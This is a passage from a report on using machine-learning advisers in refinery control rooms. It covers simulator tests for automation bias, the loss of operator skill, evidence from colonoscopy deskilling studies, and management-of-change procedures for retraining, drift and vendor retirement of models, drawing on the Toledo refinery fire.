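A trial in which the adviser is always right cannot reveal either kind of automation bias. To expose both, a site can script upsets in which the advice is sometimes correct, sometimes wrong and sometimes absent, and run the same upsets with a group that has no adviser. The Toledo fuel gas drum would make a good script, because the control room had plausible ways to get it wrong. The percentages here are invented:

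| What the adviser shows as the drum fills | Share of operators who stop the overflow |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because this group has no adviser | 60% |
| Correct: "Close the naphtha valve to the bypassed plant" | 85% |
| Wrong: "Amine solution in drum; keep draining" | 35% |
| Absent: the screen is working and shows no warning | 45% |

The experiment needs a group without an adviser, because a low success rate with an adviser could mean only that the upset is hard. If 60 percent of operators stop the overflow without an adviser, 45 percent when the adviser shows no warning, and 35 percent when it gives wrong advice, then trusting the adviser's silence lowers the success rate by 15 points and following its wrong advice lowers it by 25.

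These gaps also tell the site how good the adviser has to be. If it is right in 70 percent of upsets, silent in 20 percent and wrong in 10 percent, the overall success rate is

0.7 × 85 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.1 × 35 = 72 percent

which beats 60. If it is right in only 40 percent, silent in 40 percent and wrong in 20 percent, success falls to 59 percent, and the operators would do slightly better without it. The site can estimate the shares by replaying past upsets through the model, although a new kind of upset may be less favourable.

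Whether the results are meaningful depends on how the runs are designed. Most runs should give correct advice, because operators who get wrong advice half the time will stop trusting the software, unlike operators who have had a year of good advice from it. The wrong advice should come from the model's own mistakes in replays or from faults that really happen, such as a stuck meter, because an absurd recommendation is not a useful test. Different operators should get the wrong advice in different upsets and in a different order, so that one easy upset does not hide the effect of the wrong advice. The runs should also include long quiet stretches and some alarms unrelated to the adviser.

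Researchers should ask every group the same questions at the same points, and someone who does not know each person's group should score the recorded answers. The main result should be whether the plant stayed safe. Reaction time, workload and eye movements help explain that result but cannot replace it. The site should set its pass mark before the first run, so that nobody can adjust it to suit an adviser the company has already paid for.

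Small numbers of operators remain a problem in these tests. A refinery that can spare 24 board operators might give 12 of them the adviser and run six upsets with each person, including one upset with wrong advice. Even if none of the 12 followed the wrong advice, up to about 22 percent of operators might still do so. Vendors could get a better estimate than any one refinery can by pooling results from several sites that use the same display.

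A site can act on a bad result without abandoning the adviser. If operators follow wrong advice too often, the site can require them to confirm one independent reading before they act on a recommendation. If they do worse when the adviser shows no advice, the site can list the faults the adviser covers on the display, so that operators don't take a blank panel to mean the whole plant is fine. Each change needs its own simulator test, since operators may click through a confirmation step during an alarm flood without checking the reading.

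## Loss of operator skill over time

A simulator trial can show how operators perform with an adviser now, but not how well they would manage without it after five years of use, or how well a newcomer who has always had it would manage alone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators can lose skills when they rely on earlier kinds of automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which control room researchers still cite.

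### The ironies of automation

In the plants Bainbridge described, automatic controllers did the routine work and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator. The hardest remaining task was taking over during a failure, which required more skill than usual. But after years of watching the controllers, the operator had lost the practice needed to maintain that skill.

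Without practice, operators first lose their skill in handling the process, including the judgement of how far to move a valve and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the reading swing around the target. An operator out of practice may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

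Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall quickly only what they use often. They build that knowledge by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need a current picture of the plant, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

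In the early 1980s, automated plants could still rely on operators who had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack these manual skills. She also saw an irony in the fact that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

Operators with a machine learning adviser still work the controls themselves, so they should mostly keep their skill with the valves, but the adviser takes over noticing trouble and working out the cause. Bainbridge thought that people following computer advice would react more slowly than people who worked out the steps themselves, and would get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She based this on a handful of early experiments and had no measurements of operators who had used advice for years.

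### Forgetting, never learning and no longer checking

Operators who once diagnosed upsets well may forget how, and newcomers who have always had the adviser may never learn. Operators who still have the skill may stop using it, because checking advice that is nearly always right feels like a waste of time. This last problem is a form of automation bias, and more practice at diagnosis would do little to fix it.

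Operators may perform poorly with the adviser off because they have stopped checking, forgotten the skill, or never had it. A site can narrow down the cause by telling operators beforehand that the adviser will be off. Those who had only stopped checking will probably start again, so operators who still perform poorly have more likely forgotten the skill or never had it. Comparing veterans with people who trained on the adviser then helps to separate those two explanations.

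### How fast process-control skills fade

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured how much 240 engineering students forgot about starting a simulated waste-water plant. In three experiments, the students spent two hours learning the start-up, which took at least 13 steps. A week later, some of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes. About two weeks after the training, everyone started the plant again without help. The table gives the average output in litres for students who had no refresher and for those who practised the start-up four more times with the manual.

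| Start-up task | No refresher: after training | No refresher: two weeks later | Practice refresher: after training | Practice refresher: two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 337 | 83 | 329 | 207 |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 396 | 19 | 378 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 435 | 294 |

On the fixed-order task, the share of steps students got wrong rose from 11 to 53 percent without a refresher, and from 20 to 26 percent with practice.

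The scoring exaggerates the drop. The score after training is each student's best of four attempts, while the later score is from a first attempt, which is all a real upset allows. Even a student who forgot nothing would therefore tend to score lower the second time. The comparison between groups does not have this problem.

The task in which the later steps depend on a reading was the hardest to retain, and it is the one most like responding to an upset. The researchers also tried two other refreshers, a single test without the manual and a set of computer exercises such as putting the steps in order. On this task, the three refreshers taken together did not clearly increase output or reduce mistakes compared with no refresher. Students who did only the exercises produced less than one litre on average. A site that refreshes its operators' skills with a quiz on the procedure should not expect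 much benefit.

These students were beginners, and experienced operators presumably forget more slowly. Frank and Kluge caution that experience does not fully prevent skill loss, and that time spent on the task matters more than years in the job.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines 457 reports, covers longer gaps in practice. It estimates that people who do not use a skill lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Operators might therefore make more mistakes while staying quick, and a drill that only times them would miss the decline. The reports concern skills that involve movement, so they are only a rough guide to how diagnostic skill declines.

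A rough calculation shows how much practice an adviser can take away. In the earlier invented example, a unit has 20 steam dips a year and the adviser warns of 16. If four operators share the console equally, each used to meet a dip without warning about every two and a half months. Now each meets one about every 12 months, well beyond the 6.5 months. The operators still practise choosing which equipment to cut, because they do that after a warning too, but they get less practice at noticing a dip for themselves.

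An adviser barely reduces the practice operators get with very rare upsets. Nearly three years separated Toledo's two naphtha overflows, so hardly anyone there had practice to lose. Operators lose the most practice on upsets that happen often enough to learn from. Handling those upsets also teaches them how the plant behaves, which they need to know when something rare happens.

### When the automation itself fails

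*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) combined 18 studies comparing people using different degrees of automation, meaning how much of the work the software does for them. More automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload. When the automation failed, however, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had less situation awareness. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They also note that operators can become complacent when automation works for a long time before its first failure.

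The 18 studies included few, if any, real operators in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model with expert operators in a simulator of a whole nuclear control room. The crews ran tests on the plant's pressure relief system at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. When a relief valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of such systems.

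In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the valve had failed while the software kept working, and that a proper test would have taken the software away or made it give wrong instructions. They also thought eight crews per condition might be too few to show a difference, and noted that the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies, doubt that general models of this kind predict much about complex plants.

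If the plant fails and the adviser works, the nuclear result is mildly reassuring. If the adviser is wrong or silent, the evidence comes mainly from laboratories and suggests that operators who rely more on the adviser will do worse. Neither set of experiments followed people for years, so they are better evidence about reliance than about forgetting.

### Doctors who had used AI for three months

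Medical research has come closer to measuring skill loss in the field. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it or not depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

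The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done with the software off, a drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The software may not have caused the drop. The centres had no comparison group that never used it, and the two periods fell in different seasons. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind that matter most, found per examination did not change.

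If the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have begun to search less thoroughly and kept that habit on days when they knew the software was off. They are unlikely to have forgotten their skills in three months, since they had decades of experience and still did almost half of their examinations unaided.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such drop in Norway, measured by the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Their study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in three phases: without the AI software, with it, and without it again.

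| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' gain with the software on is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain that seems to remain after it is turned off disappears once the researchers adjust for differences between patients. So the software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but it did not measurably improve their unaided skill or harm anyone's.

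A modest decline would fit the results of both studies, although they counted different things. The estimated odds of a find after the software was introduced were between 0.53 and 0.89 times the earlier odds in the Polish data, and between 0.76 and 1.12 times for experienced doctors in the Norwegian data. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

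### From the clinic to the console

The size of the drop in the Polish study cannot be used to predict the loss of skill in a control room. A doctor may examine several patients a day and gets practice from each, while a board operator may wait months for an upset, so an operator could lose more. But the loss could also be smaller, because a plant in trouble sets off alarms and colleagues may notice too, whereas nothing tells a doctor about a missed polyp. The studies suggest that even people with long experience can change their habits, and that help from software does not build skill by itself.

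No oil or gas company appears to have published a comparison of its operators' unaided performance before and after it introduced an adviser. In 2022, Klostermann, Conein and colleagues reviewed research on highly automated, high-risk workplaces and concluded that little is known about what drives skill decay there or which refreshers slow it. The claim that advisers will erode operators' skill is plausible, but it rests on studies of students and doctors and on Bainbridge's reasoning, not on measurements in control rooms.

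### Can an adviser replace a retiring veteran?

Vendors see the same software as a way to make up for lost experience. Honeywell says its newest product helps less experienced people run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's as long-serving operators retire. Borouge's chief operating officer described the two companies' joint project as "upskilling our people". Control Global reported Thomas Klein's argument that experienced operators can anticipate an alarm from the state of the process, and that the alarm guidance at the Port Arthur refinery helps newcomers who can't.

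This argument should be taken seriously because, without an adviser, the operator would often still be a beginner. At Toledo, the CSB found that board operators often qualified on the crude unit with "minimal, if any" experience of managing upsets. The crude unit had no simulator, though at least one other unit at the refinery did.

The evening of the fire shows what can happen without such practice. At 4:56 p.m. light crude made up about a third of the crude tower's feed. A board operator who wanted less naphtha had cut the light crude to zero by 5:10, and another pump automatically replaced it with heavy crude. About 40 minutes later the change reached the tower and started the upset during which the crew opened the naphtha valve. CSB suggests that operators could have discussed and practised sudden changes of crude away from the running plant. The refinery had no procedure for losing all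 of the tower's cooling streams, as happened that evening, although losing some of them was not uncommon.

These operators had no adviser, so no adviser had weakened their skills. Software that warned them how the cut would affect the tower could have supplied knowledge they had never had the chance to gain. It is unclear whether any product on sale would have given that warning.

The vendors promise that newcomers will handle upsets better with the adviser on and will also absorb what the veterans knew. Results from the Torino simulator trial, where students reacted faster with advice, and from the less experienced Norwegian doctors support the first promise. The same studies are discouraging about the second. The Norwegian doctors kept no measurable gain after the software was removed, and the Torino students were less able to say how the plant would change after they acted.

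A company could use its next trainees to test whether an adviser's guidance helps new operators perform like veterans and whether it teaches them skills they keep without it. Half would train with the guidance and half in the usual way. After a year, both groups and some veterans would face the same simulated upsets, first with the adviser and then, on different upsets, without it. Some upsets should be ones the guidance does not cover. If the guided trainees match the veterans only with the adviser on, the company has a reason to keep the adviser running and a veteran on call. If they outperform the other trainees with the adviser off, they have learned from the guidance. Several refineries would have to pool their results to get a firm answer. Neither Honeywell nor TotalEnergies has reported how operators who learned with the guidance perform without it.

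The experienced staff who approved Port Arthur's guidance will have to check it again as the plant changes. In fifteen years, the people checking it may be ones who learned the plant from the guidance. By then, the operating records will also largely show operators following the guidance, so a model trained on those records would be learning from its own earlier advice. A company that wants to keep its veterans' knowledge needs some people who can tell when the guidance is wrong.

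### Shifts without advice

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The equivalent for an adviser is a regular shift with its messages switched off. This is easy to do, but it may not preserve operators' skill. In the Polish study, doctors did 47 percent of their later examinations without the software, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the software caused the decline, regular days without the software did not prevent it.

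If a site turns off the model's advice only on quiet shifts, operators just practise watching a steady plant, but turning it off during upsets withholds help when they need it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the model running but hide its messages from the board operator, while a second person watches the output and speaks up if something dangerous appears. The site can then also compare when the operator noticed each disturbance with when the model flagged it.

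### Simulated upsets with the adviser off

Simulator practice is the best-supported way to maintain skill, although most of the evidence comes from students. In Frank and Kluge's experiments, repeating the start-up for half an hour preserved far more skill than no practice. According to Ruhr University Bochum's (2022) summary of a review by Klostermann and colleagues, even watching a video can restore a skill, but less experienced staff gain more from hands-on exercises than from rehearsing the material mentally.

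If operators lose half of their accuracy gains in about six months, a site that depends on its operators in an upset should have them practise at least twice a year, much more often than the three-yearly refresher in US rules. They need not practise on an expensive simulator. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only training for fast, accurate reactions needs a realistic copy. A simple model of Toledo's crude tower might have been enough to show operators what happens when a third of the feed changes in 14 minutes.

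No simulator can contain a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore advised training people in general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. She saw an irony in teaching operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to supply intelligence. Simulators are also the place for operators to practise doubting the adviser. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors on a live console would reduce trust in the same way, and they could also be dangerous.

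### Asking for the operator's diagnosis first

Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept a machine's answer, as a possible remedy, but they did not test it. On a console, the software could ask the operator for a likely cause before showing its own. Bainbridge pointed to memory research that supports the idea, since people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. Operators may remember little if the display does all the interpretation for them.

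She also cited an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decision themselves and also had to check the computer. A compulsory question would add to operators' work during an alarm flood, so it is better suited to messages that leave hours or days to respond, such as a forecast that a heater will need cleaning. After an urgent event, operators can write down what they thought caused it before they open the software's explanation.

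A prompt that asks operators for the cause of a problem can become a formality. Plants once made operators log readings by hand to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Supervisors should therefore compare operators' answers with the causes that investigations later establish. If the answers are always the same, or always match the software's, the prompt is probably no longer making operators work out the cause themselves.

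### Unaided performance as a safety indicator

A site can track how well its operators handle upsets without the adviser, just as it tracks overdue valve tests. The simplest measures are how often operators bring a simulated upset under control with the adviser off and how often they name the right cause. The site should report results for people who trained with the adviser separately from results for those who learned without it.

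The indicator can detect only large changes when a site has few results. If 24 operators each run two upsets every six months, the site has 48 results. With 38 successes, or 79 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66 to 88 percent. The site would notice a large drop in skill but miss a six-point drop like the one in Poland, which took more than 1,400 examinations to detect.

Many hazard analyses assume that the operator's response to an alarm fails no more than 1 time in 10, and 48 runs can still test that assumption. Ten failures in 48 runs would put the failure rate at 12 percent or higher, enough to show that the response should not be credited as a protection layer when the adviser is off. The team would then have to restore the skill or add an engineered safeguard. To know whether the adviser caused the decline, the site also needs results from before it was switched on.

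## Management of change when the model is updated

A simulator trial or a year of good advice is evidence about one version of an adviser on the plant as it was then, and both can change. Process plants handle changes through management of change, a procedure that requires review and approval before anyone changes a process. It was developed for pipes, valves and chemicals, and is harder to apply to a model because an update can leave the console looking the same.

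### A reviewed change that misled operators

The leak that upset the Toledo refinery on the morning of the 2022 fire can be traced to a change of instrument. During a maintenance shutdown that ended in August, the refinery replaced the device that measured the water level in the bottom of the drum at the top of the crude tower. The old device used a submerged float. The new one timed radar pulses along a rod, and it used the same connections on the vessel but had a different calibration. CSB found that water now spilled into the naphtha outlet when the screen showed 69 percent, whereas the old device would have shown 100 percent at that level.

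The refinery put the work through management of change and told operators about the change before start-up, but it did not tell them that the reading had a new meaning. About six weeks later, on the evening of September 19, a board operator partly closed the drum's water valve to send more water to another unit. The level rose for about four and a half hours and stopped at 69 percent because the water had reached the outlet. On the screen, the level would have appeared to settle with almost a third of the range to spare. Water ran with the naphtha to the washing tower, cooled the tower and sent a surge of liquid to the next unit, where a relief valve opened at about 3:20 a.m. A similar surge after 7 a.m. set off the vibration that broke the drain line.

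An adviser trained before the shutdown would have given wrong advice afterwards, even with no change to its software. It would have learned that the water overflows at a reading of 100. If the old and new scales shared a zero, a water level that used to read 50 would now read about 35, so the adviser would also have mistaken normal operation for a low level.

### The US rule, item by item

The Code of Federal Regulations requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process, but it does not mention models. OSHA's non-binding guidance, in an appendix to the rule, counts computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks as equipment changes. The argument that software which only gives advice is not process equipment is weak where operating procedures tell people to act on the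 software's messages, because changing the messages then changes what people do.

The company must address five matters before any change. Suppose a refinery wants to retrain its steam-dip model after a maintenance shutdown.

The technical basis is the reason for the change, such as three missed dips since the shutdown. Having more data is a poor reason. The record should show which months of data the engineers used, which hours they removed and how they labelled the rest. While the adviser was in use, each dip that operators averted after a warning left a misleading example in the data, because the conditions for a dip were there but no dip followed. The better the old version worked, the more of these examples there will be. Engineers should mark the hours when somebody acted on a warning and keep them out of the "no dip" examples.

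The review of safety and health effects should cover what happens if the new version misses a dip, and whether the hazard analysis relies on the operator responding to the model's messages. It should also cover other software on the same console. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* reports that companies often assess each AI system separately, without considering how the systems will work together.

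The company must also consider changes to operating procedures. If the new version warns eight minutes ahead instead of 12, a load-shedding procedure that assumes 12 minutes of warning is out of date. A separate clause requires the company to update its written process safety information if the change affects it.

The necessary time period matters most for temporary changes. An engineer who raises a threshold to quiet the adviser during a noisy start-up may forget to lower it. The approval should have an end date, after which the software restores the old threshold.

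Authorisation is the last of the five. Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer at Havtil, says that many AI developers who come from other industries have limited knowledge of risk and barrier management. An operations supervisor and a process engineer who knows the unit should therefore sign off on the retrained model, along with the person who retrained it.

The company must then inform and train operators, and any maintenance and contract staff whose tasks the change affects, before the changed part of the process starts up. At Toledo, the company did this but left out the fact that mattered. A useful notice would describe what will change for the operator, for example "warnings now come about eight minutes ahead, and the model no longer covers dips that start at boiler 2". The notice also has to reach every crew. On the afternoon of the Toledo fire, managers and engineers discussed ways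 to steady the crude tower, and one of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it. The night shift did not know about the options.

A pre-startup safety review is a final check that procedures and training are in place. The rule requires one for a modified facility only if the modification changes the written safety information, and retraining an adviser will rarely do that. A site that wants a final check before releasing a model has to add one to its own procedure.

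### Same name, different model

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new pump with the same capacity, pressure rating and materials qualifies, so the site can install it without a review. A vendor might argue that a retrained model also qualifies if it has the same name, inputs and display, and still catches the promised 85 percent of dips.

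The most important thing about an adviser is how it behaves in an upset that nobody has recorded, and no one can write that into a specification. This weakens the case for treating an updated model as a like-for-like replacement, as engineers would a new pump. The case still has some force, since no two pumps are identical either and a specification needs to cover only what matters. But engineers know which properties of a pump matter and can measure them on a test stand.

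Two versions of a model can also have the same score but miss different events. Suppose both catch 17 of 20 past dips. The old version missed three that began with power failures, and the new one misses three that began with a boiler trip. Operators who had learned to watch the power supply themselves would now need to watch the boiler instead.

A retrained model is not a replacement in kind, even if its name and score stay the same. The exemption for replacements in kind does cover an exact copy, such as the same model file, threshold and supporting software on a new server. An engineer can check the copy by running a month of old readings through both servers and confirming that every output matches.

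### Pipelines and changed alarm limits

The federal rule for liquid pipelines, in eCFR's *Control room management*, requires companies to coordinate with control room staff on changes that could affect control room operations. Specifically, control room representatives, managers and field staff must plan physical changes to the pipeline together, and field staff must contact the control room when they make a change that affects its operations. The general duty to coordinate covers a retrained model, but the joint-planning duty probably does not, because retraining is not a physical change.

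The pipeline regulator interprets these duties broadly. In answers to companies' questions, PHMSA (2018) says that field staff have to report even routine transmitter calibrations. The control room also has to take part in discussions of piping changes that don't affect the SCADA data, because a new mainline valve, for example, may close faster or slower than the old one. An adviser that estimates how long a controller has to act would then give wrong estimates even with accurate readings.

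The rule also requires a point-to-point verification when a company adds or moves field equipment, or makes other changes to equipment or displays that affect safety. Someone compares the value at each instrument with the value on the controller's screen. PHMSA requires the company to check every changed point, and expects same-day checks for points that controllers already use. After calibrating an instrument, the company must also check its safety-related alarm limits and descriptions before PHMSA considers the calibration complete. A site with an adviser could add a step to the same job to confirm that the adviser receives the new value and that its training data used the same scale.

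Some companies lack even the basic procedure. Pipeline Performance Group, a consultancy, quotes an official notice to a pipeline company whose control room manual did not require the coordination.

ISA-18.2 requires changes to alarm limits to be reviewed and approved. PHMSA says controllers should not be able to change limits set at the critical maximum or minimum, but may adjust earlier operational warnings. If a model's score triggers an alarm, the threshold for that score is also an alarm limit. Controllers could reasonably adjust the threshold for a heater-cleaning forecast, but not the one for a leak.

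### What alters an adviser

Several kinds of change can alter the advice on the console:

- Retraining changes the numbers inside the model, and so its response to any reading.
- A new threshold changes a single number, but that number decides which events the model catches.
- An edited prompt, the standing instructions for a language model, can change the advice while the model stays the same. So can an edit to the document store, the files that the model searches. If an engineer adds a revised procedure but leaves the old one in the store, the assistant may quote either.
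- A vendor's new version of a hosted language model replaces the whole model, sometimes without any action by the site.
- A recalibrated transmitter, a new crude oil, a bypassed unit or a replaced valve leaves the software untouched but can make it wrong.

Changes in the plant are the easiest to miss, because a technician recalibrating a transmitter has no reason to think of a model. A register of which models use which tags would help, because the form for changing a tag could then automatically list the affected models and send a copy to the engineer responsible for each. Port Arthur's alarm guidance alone covers more than 300 tags, too many to track from memory.

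### Models that a vendor can withdraw

A language-model assistant may run on the plant's own computers or send its questions to a model on a vendor's servers. If the vendor hosts the model, the vendor decides how long it stays available.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. It has scheduled the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 to shut down on December 11, 2026, 16 months after the version's date. At that pace, a refinery would go through nearly four models in the five years between updates of its hazard analysis. GPT-4o, the model connected to the reactor test rig, has only three months between OpenAI's notice in October 2026 and its shutdown in January 2027. A site therefore has to check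 the dates for its own model as well as the general policy.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model (*Model deprecations*). Requests to a retired model fail, so an assistant that depends on it stops working.

Some companies fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own documents. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of it, and from January 6, 2027, customers of its self-serve service can no longer train new ones. OpenAI also set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its model-testing tools, so a site that kept its acceptance tests there had to move them.

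A model can also change without the site doing anything. According to Intertwine's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments on its cloud service starting March 9, 2026. A plant's software could then keep sending questions to the same address and get answers from a different model.

These notice periods are short compared with the time a plant needs to collect evidence. A unit with 20 upsets a year has about three in 60 days and ten in six months. A site can gain time by specifying a dated version of the model, running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, or buying dedicated capacity, which OpenAI sometimes offers after it shuts a model down. It can also prepare work instructions beforehand, as Honeywell does, because the verified text stays the same when the vendor retires the model that wrote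 it.

### Losing accuracy without an update

Havtil warns that models may gradually become less accurate as the world and the data change, and that they need more continuous monitoring and maintenance than traditional systems. In a refinery, this loss of accuracy, which engineers call model drift, can come from fouled heat exchangers, an ageing catalyst or a slow shift in the mix of crude oils.

Sometimes the readings move outside the range of the model's training data. Software can detect this by counting how often each reading falls outside its range. Sometimes the readings stay within range but mean something different, as with Toledo's water level. A range check would miss this, so the site has to watch the results.

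Suppose a model misses 15 percent of steam dips and the unit has five dips in a quarter. The model would miss three or more by chance in about 3 percent of such quarters, so three misses are a good reason to investigate. For events that happen once in several years, a site cannot count misses this way. It can only check the inputs, replay old upsets and ask after each plant change whether the old data still apply.

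Drift can also look like an improvement to operators. If a transmitter's readings shift away from the region that triggers warnings, false alerts become rarer. An unexplained fall in alerts therefore deserves as much attention as an unexplained rise.

### Taking an update from the engineer to the console

A site can't examine every update equally closely, so it should sort them by the worst they could do.

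| What the update could do | Example | Minimum before release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, if the copy is exact | Same model file on a new server | Confirm identical outputs on a month of old readings |
| Change an alert that day-shift engineers read | Retrained forecast of heater cleaning | Replay of past events and a short shadow run |
| Change what an operator does on shift | Retrained steam-dip model, new threshold, edited prompt | Full review, replay, shadow run and release to one console |
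| Add a new recommendation, or affect a safeguard in the hazard analysis | Advice to close a feed valve | All of these, plus an updated hazard analysis and a simulator trial |

The retrained steam-dip model needs a full review because operators shed load when it warns them. Engineers first replay recorded readings from past upsets through the old and new versions. The new version must not have trained on those upsets, or it may have memorised them. The site therefore has to set some upsets aside permanently, even though it has few to train on.

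The engineers should compare the versions event by event. For example, if the old version caught 24 of 30 dips and the new one catches 26, the new version may have gained five dips and lost three. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to three would be very common, so this is little evidence of improvement. Whatever the total, the engineers should examine the three lost dips closely. If all three began with the same boiler, the new version has a gap that the engineers need to fix or tell operators about.

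The next step is shadow running, in which the new version runs on live data and the software records its output without showing it to operators. A check every ten minutes for three months gives about 13,000 checks, enough for a good estimate of the false-alert rate, but that period includes only about five dips. Shadow running also reveals faults that a replay cannot, such as a live feed that sends pressure in different units or arrives two minutes late. The old version stays on the console during the shadow run, and an engineer examines each case in which the two versions disagree.

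The site then releases the new version to one console and trains that console's crews. Operators who also work at other consoles would be using both versions. PHMSA faced a similar problem when companies updated the display symbols on only some of their pipeline consoles. It accepted the mixture only where controllers and supervisors did not move between updated and older consoles. The same condition would suit a new model, and if the site can't meet it, the display should at least show which version is running.

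The site must also be able to restore the old version quickly. To do so, it needs the old model file, threshold, prompt and documents, the calculations that prepare the readings, and the old versions of the supporting software. Someone should practise the switch before the release. But if the site retrained the model because a shutdown had changed the plant, the old version is already out of date, and it is safer to switch the adviser off. Switching it off is the only option if the vendor hosted the old model and has retired it.

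The conditions for withdrawal should be on paper before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version. For the steam-dip model they might be:

- a dip that the new version missed and the old one, still running in shadow, caught
- five false alerts in a week, when the shadow run averaged one
- advice that contradicts a written procedure
- a reading that the adviser received late or in the wrong units

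If false alerts were independent, five in a week would happen by chance only about once in five years. In practice they cluster, so the site should set this threshold from its own shadow run. The shift supervisor should be able to withdraw the adviser without asking the engineers, and the next crew should learn from the handover notes that it is off.

### What a replay can prove

The test with the clearest result, a replay in which the new version misses nothing, proves less than it seems to. If the model's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent upsets is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still gives at least a 5 percent chance of a perfect score is

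m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. With 30 upsets it is 9.5 percent. So a model that caught all 30 might still miss nearly one upset in ten, at 95 percent confidence. Getting that figure down to 1 percent takes about 300 upsets without a miss, as it would for a shutdown function. With a single miss in 30, the limit rises to about 15 percent.

A refinery unit will not have 300 recorded upsets of one kind. Engineers can add simulated upsets, but these test the model only against the physics in the simulator. Cutting 30 upsets into ten pieces each does not produce 300 independent examples, because pieces of the same upset resemble one another. Even 30 separate upsets may come from only four or five causes.

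The false-alert rate is much easier to measure than recall, since a year of ordinary operation contains more than 50,000 checks. This can distort the choice of updates, because engineers will see that a new version gives fewer false alerts but are unlikely to notice that it also catches slightly fewer upsets. If each of ten updates lowers recall by two points, recall falls from 85 to 65 percent even though every replay looked acceptable. A site should therefore compare each new version with the first approved version as well as with the one it replaces.

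### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices have the same difficulty. They can improve a learning system with new data, but they must normally apply to the regulator before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows them to get certain changes approved beforehand, in what it calls a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

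1. A description of each planned change, specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for making it, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria written in advance, and release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

FDA's August 2025 edition keeps these three parts. Once the agency authorises a device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The protocol should identify what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift, and explain how users will learn about an update. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for going back to an earlier version. The manufacturer generally has to apply again to change the plan itself.

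One of the agency's hypothetical examples closely resembles a control room adviser. Software in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) stays within a set margin of the original device's. Comparing each update with the original instead of the previous version prevents small losses of recall from adding up over, say, ten updates.

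In another version of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability. The manufacturer cannot add this claim under the plan, although it sounds like an improvement, because the plan included no way to test predictions. Similarly, a refinery that approved an adviser to explain alarms should conduct a new review before accepting an update that makes forecasts.

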